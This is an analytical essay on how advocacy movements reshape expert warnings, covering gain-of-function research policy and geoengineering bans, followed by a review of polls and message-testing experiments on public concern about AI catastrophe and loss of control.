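Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains are dangerous and to design vaccines. In 2011, two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air, and some researchers asked what would happen if one of these viruses escaped the lab.

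The question became more urgent in the summer of 2014, when US government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That July a group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had properly compared the risks with the benefits. More than 300 people signed the group's statement. One of its founders, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, later estimated with Thomas Inglesby that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiments, calculated a far smaller risk.

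The group got a hearing without a mass movement, and few people outside science noticed the two decisions that followed. In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after the government adopted case-by-case review.

COVID-19 changed that when many Republicans concluded that the virus had escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had received American research money, and blamed both China and the NIH. Others think the evidence points to infected animals, and the question remains open. Lipsitch's argument did not depend on the answer, because it rested on the general rate of laboratory accidents. But people on the right could now point to actual deaths and a suspected source, while Lipsitch had offered only probabilities.

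President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that stopped federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and promised a detailed policy within 120 days. Conservative coverage, such as AllSides' *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research* (2025), linked the order to the supposed leak in Wuhan and emphasised the end of funding for such work in China and Iran. The September deadline passed without the policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Eight weeks after the deadline, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, was still pressing the administration about it. This suggests the movement cared about more than punishing China, since that aim alone would have given it little reason to pursue a missed regulatory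 deadline.

The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026. It bars federal money for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily, resisting treatment or evading vaccines (Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). It also bars federal money for recreating extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu. An independent government board will review doubtful projects. Those who break the rules risk losing federal life-science grants for five years. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November.

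Biosecurity experts have on the whole judged the policy harshly, including some who had wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch thinks it could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to scare scientists away from all infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the policy was a step towards holding other countries to high standards, but that at home the government should invest in safe facilities "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research".

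The 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 suggest what can go wrong when a movement takes up a threat on its own terms. Huxiu reports that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that worried the Cambridge Working Group. Earlier rules focused on a limited list of agents, but this policy appears to cover all pathogens. It also has a category for research with "countries of concern". Yet it does not cover privately funded laboratories, where a virus could escape just as easily. Officials have said only that they will explore ways to regulate them.

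The policy bans funding for "mirror life", a provision that closely fits the concerns of existential-risk advocates. Mirror life means microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. None exist yet, but in late 2024 a group of prominent biologists warned that they might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some scientists think a ban is premature. A popular campaign against mirror life is hard to imagine, but the ban was part of a policy that owed much of its political support to anger about Wuhan.

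A movement can even win a ban because of a false belief. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. Some climate scientists oppose it, partly because temperatures could jump if governments began spraying and then suddenly stopped. Tennessee banned it in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Much of the pressure on their legislators came from people who believe in "chemtrails", the idea that the authorities deliberately spray chemicals that form the white trails behind aircraft. Florida's law also forbids cloud seeding, an old method of making rain, and requires airports to report aircraft equipped to modify the weather. None of the three states can stop another country from spraying particles over the whole planet, which is what worries the scientists.

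### What kept a warning accurate

Of all these groups, the Cambridge review board stayed closest to the experts' worry, probably in large part because its members had months to study one narrow question and could cross-examine scientists who disagreed. The people who signed Rifkin's statement had only an email to go on. But Cambridge also had advantages that Congress could not easily copy, since the dispute concerned laboratories in one city and neither national party had a position on it.

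Carpenter found that organisations tend to refuse issues that clash with their existing work, but in the disputes over cloning and viruses, much of the damage came from issues fitting old commitments too closely. Abortion opponents had decided what an embryo was long before Dolly, so cloning became another dispute about embryos. Many Republicans already distrusted China and federal health officials, and a general problem of laboratory safety became an argument about who had caused one pandemic. Vellucci had a grudge against Harvard but no settled views about bacteria, so he could change his vote without betraying anyone. Polarisation, one of the dangers Leicht predicts, did most harm where the parties had taken sides before the specialists' warning reached them.

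The nanotechnology debate went wrong in a different way. ETC wrote four pages about grey goo, newspapers covered nothing else, and scientists who feared for their funding then treated the entire subject as a fantasy. Even when advocates brief a careful ally, they can't control which part of its work newspapers will report.

A movement that redefines the threat may still win far more than specialists could alone. Lipsitch's colleagues won a three-year pause covering three kinds of virus. After the political right took up the issue, the result was a funding ban across all pathogens. Whether this is better depends on how the new board applies the vague wording, and a future president could undo the policy as easily as Trump replaced the last one. Cambridge's ordinance has outlasted the alarm that produced it by almost fifty years. The citizens on the board that shaped it could start from the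 detailed rules for a safe laboratory that the NIH had published on the day of the first hearing.

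## What surveys show about belief and priority

Most Americans now say they worry about an AI catastrophe and want more regulation, yet hardly any of them name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. Some polls ask whether AI could cause a catastrophe, others whether the government should regulate it, and a few how it compares with everything else people care about. Respondents have only a few seconds to answer a question the pollster chose, whereas the Cambridge review board spent months on a single question.

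### Worry about catastrophe

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73 percent of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll on the same subject that week, but "terrified" seems too strong for people who see a moderate risk. The heads of AI companies had just been calling for a slowdown, so some of the worry may fade as that news does.

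In a survey, "concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to dread. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 percent of 1,509 US adults polled in the summer of 2025 were concerned about "AI dominating humans". That figure includes 28 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned, while the other 41 percent chose one of two stronger answers. The scale had three levels of concern and only one answer for no concern, so a person with slight doubts had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all".

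The September figures are evidence against Alfour's claim that most lay people have never heard of the risk, at least in the United States. They are not conclusive, because some people will say they are concerned about a threat they first heard of in the survey question.

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked the milder question of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 percent of 3,488 adults were more concerned in June 2026, and only 9 percent were more excited. The concerned share rose from 38 to 52 percent between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has changed little since. ChatGPT spread and the two public statements about extreme risk came out during that year, but a question about daily life cannot show which of them contributed to the rise.

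The overall concerned share has been flat since 2023 because changes in two age groups roughly cancel out. It rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 56 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

### Support for rules

Polls on regulation produce the largest majorities. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

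In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Pew survey, from February, in which 63 percent of 5,119 adults thought so. The figure is probably about right, since two pollsters got almost the same result eight months apart.

Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40 percent of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37 percent called it very urgent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used more balanced wording when it asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little, 22 percent said about the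 right amount and 8 percent said too much.

Support for rules has limits, though. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. ControlAI could reply that it wants to prohibit only superintelligence. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

### Polls that advocates pay for

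In a February 2026 poll for the Future of Life Institute, Tavern Research asked Americans about a set of principles for AI. Support ranged from 69 to 80 percent, depending on the principle.

Polls written by their sponsors tend to overstate public support. The sponsor chooses which ideas to test and usually words them as attractively as it can, rarely mentioning what a rule would cost or what its opponents say. Some people agree with almost any reasonable statement, and the sponsor doesn't have to publish disappointing results.

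In October 2023 the polling firm Deltapoll interviewed more than 1,000 adults in each of nine countries for the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, commissioned by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It asked whether they agreed, almost word for word, with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement ranged from 40 percent in Germany to 56 percent in South Korea. No more than 13 percent disagreed in any country, so at least three in ten people in every country took neither side. Many of them would probably have agreed if the survey had offered no neutral answers, so a pollster who wanted a higher figure could have left those answers out.

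Still, the Tavern figures are broadly in line with independent polls. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies, more than any of the institute's principles received. The larger problem, which independent polls share, is that survey respondents can endorse human control of AI without giving anything up.

### How high AI ranks

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. *Most Important Problem* reports that 30 percent mentioned the government or poor leadership in September 2026, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1 percent between March and September.

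Some concern about AI could be counted under another heading, such as jobs. But only 1 percent of respondents named unemployment in September, so that category can't include much of it.

An issue can score 1 percent and still matter to many people, because a question that asks for the most important problem misses issues that people would put third or fourth. The environment, including climate change, also scored 1 percent. In AP-NORC's *2026*, a December 2025 poll, people could list up to five priorities for the government, and 22 percent of Democrats mentioned the environment. The economy, immigration and health care still led.

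The best evidence that AI has become a prominent public concern comes from a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. This doesn't contradict Gallup's result, since people could choose several concerns and were thinking about the future. They seem to expect AI to become a serious problem, but a politician facing election this year has more reason to worry about food prices.

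The nuclear freeze had the same weakness: most Americans supported it but voted on other issues.

Opinion has moved much faster on data centres, a nearby and visible part of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people in early 2026, and again about four months later in the summer, whether they would support new data centres in their area. Opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65 to 68 percent, which is within the margin of error.

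### Seismic's survey and the idea of grievance

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 60 percent worried that it would disrupt human relationships, and 57 percent worried about jobs. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one, according to the press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025).

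Trippenbach and colleagues argue that AI ranked low because most people see it as one of many forces "making life in the 21st century more pressured and less stable", rather than as a separate problem. In the survey, men and better-off people were more optimistic about AI, while women and people on lower incomes worried more. Other research by the communications firm Edelman had found that wealthier people trust institutions more and that poorer people more often feel aggrieved. Combining the two findings, Seismic's team argues that people who think the system works for them see AI as part of a system that works, while people who think it is rigged see AI as the latest thing that the powerful are doing to them.

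If this is right, a union or a populist movement could take up AI without learning a new subject, because its members could connect AI to complaints they already have. But as with McCoy's argument about unaccountable power, remedying the grievance might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. It combines averages from separate surveys, which cannot show that the people who distrust institutions also fear AI, or that their distrust causes the fear. Seismic's choice of audiences also fits the theory poorly. The team sorted respondents into twenty groups by their answers to fifteen questions about AI and the world, then picked out the groups most worried about AI and most likely to take civic action. One of the two groups it favoured, the "World Guardians", is more affluent than average and feels fairly secure at work. Members of the other,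 the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", are often highly educated and use AI eagerly. Some of them sounded aggrieved in focus groups, though, and one participant from Illinois complained that "tech bros" just see dollar signs.

A Swedish survey makes the theory look even weaker. Futurion (2026) found that Swedes were more negative about AI's effects, especially on unemployment and disinformation, than people in the five countries Seismic had surveyed a year earlier. Sweden is one of the more trusting societies in Europe, so a general sense of grievance is unlikely to be the main explanation. The year between the surveys may explain some of the difference.

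### Did fear of losing control collapse?

Trippenbach and colleagues, writing for Seismic, describe concern about loss of control as steady at around 60 percent, citing a British government survey from 2023 and their own from 2025. This conflicts with a claim that circulated in 2026, according to which the Seismic survey showed such concern falling from 67 to 36 percent in two years. A fall of almost half would be bad news for the advocates who spent those two years warning people.

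The two accounts probably rest on different kinds of question. Pollsters can ask how worried people are about losing control of AI, and people can say they are equally worried about everything else. Or pollsters can ask people to pick the biggest few risks from a list, so that loss of control has to compete with job losses and scams. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did both in 2023. In its nine-country survey, it asked about each risk separately, and in nearly every country more than half of respondents were worried about humans losing control. In Britain, its *Public Attitudes to Data and AI* asked people for the top risks to society, and only 34 percent chose loss of control, compared with 45 percent for jobs, the top choice.

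So the 67 percent figure seems to come from the first kind of question and the 36 percent figure from the second. If so, the apparent drop is not evidence that opinion changed. Counting only the strongest answers could also produce a similar drop, as Verasight's scale shows.

"Steady" is also slightly too strong, because the 2023 and 2025 surveys covered different sets of countries. Survey wording can be ambiguous too. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Futurism, 67 percent expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. Someone who agreed might have been thinking of a superintelligence that nobody could shut down, or only of fake videos. Participants in Seismic's focus groups also spoke of losing control, but they meant control over their own working lives.

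### The gap between the parties

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that Democrats had caught up, with the share who were more concerned than excited rising from 31 percent in 2021 to 51 percent in 2025. On fear of extinction, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found almost no political gap in 2023 and a large one in 2026.

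| Question | Period | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023 to 2025 | 59% to 50% | 46% to 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | 2024 to early 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 2024 to early 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% |
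| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Early to mid-2026 | 53% to 58% | 77% to 80% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov; conservatives and liberals) | 2023 to 2026 | 45% to 44% | 42% to 61% |

Part of this shift has little to do with AI. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so a change of president would by itself have moved the two parties' confidence in opposite directions. That explains less about views of the companies, on which the parties agreed in 2024 and differed by 12 points in 2026. Some voters may have concluded from Trump's opposition to a slowdown that the companies were on his side.

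Leicht feared that one party would adopt the cause and the other would turn against it. So far, only the adoption has begun. Liberals account for the entire gap in YouGov's figures, since conservatives are about as worried as they were three years ago. In Annenberg's summer poll, just 9 percent of Republicans thought the government had regulated AI too much, compared with 8 percent of Democrats. Most Republicans who didn't want more regulation thought the current amount was about right.

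In the October poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, which leaves the issue open to both. But 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, which gives Democrats a reason to campaign on it. A Democratic campaign against Trump's record could push Republican voters toward the opposite position.

### Union members, churchgoers and parents

National polls are poorly suited to measuring what the members of a particular movement think. Annenberg's published results divide people by party, age and how often they use AI, but not by church or union. Even if Annenberg had asked about church or union membership, the groups would be small. Roughly one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so a sample of 1,320 adults would include perhaps 70 members. With Annenberg's weighting, the margin of error for a group that size is about 15 points either way, so a result of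 60 percent could mean anything from 45 to 75 percent. Evangelicals and Catholics each make up around a fifth of American adults, so the margin for each would be about 8 points.

Seismic's groups don't fill this gap because they are not movements. An advocate can aim advertisements at the World Guardians, but the people in that group don't know they belong to it.

In the summer, 58 percent of adults told Annenberg that they expected AI to harm employment over the next ten years. But when Annenberg asked about people's own jobs earlier in the year, only 29 percent worried about losing work or hours, which is about two in five of those who were working. A union organiser may therefore meet many members who think that AI threatens jobs in general but not theirs.

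Democrats and Republicans differ less over AI's harm to children than over its harm to jobs or the environment. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans expected AI to make children less safe online. The figures were 66 and 50 percent for harm to jobs, and 58 and 37 percent for harm to the environment. An advocate who wants to use the same near-term concern with a conservative church and a liberal union would probably do best to start with children.

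## Tests of messages, in experiments and in person

A poll can show that parents worry about what AI will do to their children, but advocates also need to know whether a message about children would get those parents to act. Several research teams have tried to find out. The test that advocates discuss most gave a discouraging result for messages that lead with extinction.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where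 it came fourth.

### How to read the ranking

The test used maximum difference scaling. On each of 15 screens, a respondent saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times, and each message was shown about 3,540 times in total. Making respondents choose avoids a problem with ordinary ratings, where many people give everything a high mark.

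In its simplest form, a message's score is the percentage of showings in which people picked it as best, minus the percentage in which they picked it as worst. A message picked as best 35 percent of the time and worst 15 percent of the time would score 20. An average message is picked as best a quarter of the time and worst a quarter of the time, so it scores zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all 18 are very effective, and one would still come top if all 18 were useless.

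The scores rank the messages' appeal but can't show that any of them changed anyone's mind, because there was no comparison group that answered the questions without seeing the messages. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and picking a message on a screen is much easier than ringing a politician's office.

Each theme was also tested with only a few messages, although these were shown thousands of times. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line, about a person whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero. A clumsy line or two could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

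Their focus groups also raise doubts about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about children may therefore be a safer choice, since the three tested had the most consistent scores.

Trippenbach and colleagues disclose that the work came from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All three have a professional interest in campaigns or policy, and the paper presents the test as validation of a case it makes from psychology and polling. But Trippenbach and colleagues want to reduce extinction risk themselves, so they had no obvious reason to hope the extinction messages would fail.

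### A second test puts the environment first

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 people. According to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), environmental harm best predicted willingness to act, and extinction came last. On the lab's index, the environment scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14.

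Seismic's team had not tested the environment, so the two rankings don't conflict over first place, but they do differ on jobs. The lab surveyed British adults and Seismic surveyed Americans, who have weaker protection at work, which might explain some of the difference. The lab's result also fits Seismic's focus groups, where people said they worried about jobs but didn't see what politics could do.

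This trial came closer to measuring action, because participants could sign a real petition for AI regulation and more than a quarter did. But an index doesn't show how many more signatures one argument produced than another. If each person read one argument, each argument had roughly 300 readers, and the margin of error on a difference in signing rates would be about 7 percentage points. The lab also reported that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. But researchers can't randomly assign people to be angry, and people already inclined to act may simply have been angrier.

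The lab's ties to the climate movement give it an interest in the results. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding request for this research on Manifund, says that the lab's founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion and that its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. That fund has since moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so a result that put the environment first suited it. These interests don't explain why extinction came last in both tests.

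### Why extinction might rank last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations but admit they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI.

Their first explanation is terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. The paper's own data fit this poorly. Searches about AI and suicide jumped in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old, and far exceeded searches for "AI extinction". Messages about weapons of mass destruction also beat the extinction messages, though both are about mass death. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues reported that a group of laboratories had repeated one of the theory's classic experiments and found no effect.

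The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. That might put someone off a long scenario with dates. But a one-line message doesn't require extrapolation, and most Americans already think AI is developing too fast.

The third is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The effect concerns memory rather than politics, but it is consistent with Ketelaars's study of protesters, who responded best to frames about everyday life.

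Another possible explanation for the ranking is that many people don't believe AI will kill everyone. Advocates should change the subject if people can't bear to think about death, but they need better evidence or a more trusted speaker if people are unconvinced.

### Making a distant risk feel close

The self-reference explanation has had the most direct test, though on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked people to spend six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives after an imagined event, while an AI system suggested the next few words. In one experiment, 1,007 people were asked to imagine that cuts to science funding had left them waiting 14 months for a specialist. In the other, 894 people were asked to imagine that someone had attacked the satellites that many everyday services depend on. One comparison group read a story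 by an expert on the same issue, and another used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

The table expresses each difference in standard deviations. A difference of 0.38 would move an average person past about 65 percent of the comparison group.

| Subject | Compared with | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
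| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite attack | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but opinions about policy changed much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had already made up their minds about science funding, which gets about thirty times as much news coverage. Loss of control over AI is probably more like satellites in this respect, at least until the parties take firm positions on it.

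Extinction would be a harder subject than either. A writer can describe a day when the card machine stops working, but once everyone in a story has died, there is little left to describe. Even with satellites, the most common complaint was implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, like the workers who thought about retraining instead of legislation. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured the effects immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effects lasted.

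### Whether extinction talk crowds out other worries

People who work on present harms often object that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. If that were true, a union would have good reason to keep existential-risk advocates at a distance.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with about 10,800 people in total. Participants saw different accounts of AI's risks. The catastrophic accounts made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which they still ranked higher. Hoes is not an ally of the advocates. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her calling the catastrophic risks "sci-fi doom" when she announced the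 result.

This is good evidence about individuals, who can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either. But an organisation, such as a union with one policy officer, would have to divide its time between them, and the original complaint was largely about money and politicians' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that attention to long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

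### What readers of bleak articles concluded

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers' opinions, and found that it made little difference. To check that reading could change opinions, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The analysis covered the 97 readers who passed a comprehension test.

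These readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably, and they lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of the evidence as Bayes factors. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the data on safety testing were about 37 times more likely. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't necessarily mean they changed a lot.

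The result on loss of control, the main subject of most extinction messages, was inconclusive, perhaps partly because the researchers asked different questions before and after. They also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the shift could come simply from spending half an hour or so thinking about AI.

The loss of confidence in testing could cause trouble for a broad coalition. Mandatory tests are one of the few demands that existential-risk advocates, parents and unions could easily share, and Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to them. A reader who concludes that tests don't work might instead support a ban on superintelligence, as ControlAI would like, or decide that nothing can be done.

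### An hour with an advocate at Harvard

An extinction message did better with an audience that had an hour to listen. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, spent another 35 in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their answers.

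The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, which overstates the change, as 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Ten people are too few to draw a conclusion about experts, but the pattern among newcomers resembles the one in the satellite experiment, where people who knew little about the issue also tended to change their views more.

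Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of these listeners already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Like the law students in Nairobi, they had chosen to come, here to hear about a book whose title states its conclusion. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second, the matched sample would exaggerate the effect. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. There was also no comparison group, so we can't separate the effect of his arguments from the effect of sitting for an hour among people who agreed with him.

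The event is some evidence that ordinary people can engage with extinction to some degree, but much weaker evidence of what they would do next. Changed opinions may be a poor guide to action, according to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). In two large experiments, AI systems discussed political issues with people, each issue linked to a real British petition, and the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on action.

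### Keeping the threat and changing the values

Most of these tests compare messages about different topics, such as jobs and extinction. Moral reframing keeps the topic but changes the reason given for caring about it, so that the argument appeals to the listener's values instead of the speaker's.

Without help, people rarely appeal to the values of those they want to persuade. When the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, only about 9 percent appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly. Conservatives writing for liberals on another issue did no better. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer wrote such arguments themselves. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals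 supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor people and minorities get ahead. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), describing pollution as contamination of something pure largely closed the gap between conservatives and liberals on the environment.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Day, Fiske and colleagues found in *Shifting Liberal and Conservative Attitudes Using Moral Foundations Theory* (2014) that suitable moral language reliably strengthened opinions people already held. It moved conservatives towards liberal positions in one of their two studies, but did not move liberals towards conservative ones. In a more recent experiment, a chatbot argued for transgender rights in terms that matched each person's moral values. Support rose, but part of the gain had disappeared a week later.

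There seems to be no published test of moral reframing on loss of control or engineered pandemics. One would be worth running, because reframing might avoid the dilution that comes with a jobs message, which brings in people who want something else. An advocate could tell a conservative congregation that a few companies are trying to build something nobody could govern, and that people have no right to hand over a responsibility God gave them. The advocate could make the same demand to a roomful of liberals by saying that a handful of billionaires are gambling with everyone's lives without asking.

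### On the doorstep

A volunteer for Alex Bores, who ran in a 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, has described talking to voters about AI risk. The volunteer had canvassed for various campaigns for about 160 hours since 2020, including about five shifts for Bores in the previous month. The volunteer reported that roughly 90 percent of voters who began a conversation stayed for all of it, keeping to the volunteer's subject and terms, which had never happened with another issue. The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour.

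A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave their contact details, and the volunteer guessed that the voter had become at least 15 percent more likely to vote for Bores. Campaigners' record on such guesses is poor. When the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections was zero. They found some effects in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party, so Bores's volunteers had a better chance than most.

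The voters had also selected themselves. The volunteer worked in a district full of university graduates and mostly talked to people who had stopped to read a flyer, and someone who finds the whole subject ridiculous would not have stopped.

It is also unclear what these voters agreed with. The volunteer talked about AI that "we could lose control over" and about companies racing ahead without regard for safety, and avoided asking anyone to rank extinction above unemployment. A critic replied that most people would take this to mean control by big companies and governments, and compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who learns that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spacecraft. The volunteer answered that the two groups can still agree to build better telescopes. This is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, and it works as long as both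 sides want the same policy. Other volunteers for Bores had similar success without mentioning extinction, which suggests that mentioning it may not have mattered much.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI has used the extinction frame more openly, and with people who have more power. By mid-May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. By the end of that year more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had publicly backed its campaign. A team of about three people did most of this work.

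That is hard to reconcile with the pessimism of Bliss's interviewees about getting policymakers to take extinction seriously. Parliamentarians are evidently willing to support a statement that mentions it. The statement notes that leading scientists and AI executives have called extinction a global priority, and it describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security. But its supporters ask only that the government keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, which a Labour member could endorse just by agreeing with their own party's manifesto. ControlAI's full demand, a prohibition on superintelligence, goes much further.

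Counting supporters also reveals little about the effect of the briefings. If a group invites 300 legislators to a meeting, 100 accept, and 40 of those sign, the group can truthfully report that 40 percent of the people it briefed signed. But only 13 percent of the people it invited did, and those who accepted were probably the most interested to begin with. Perhaps 25 of the 40 would have signed in reply to an email, in which case the meetings won 15 supporters.

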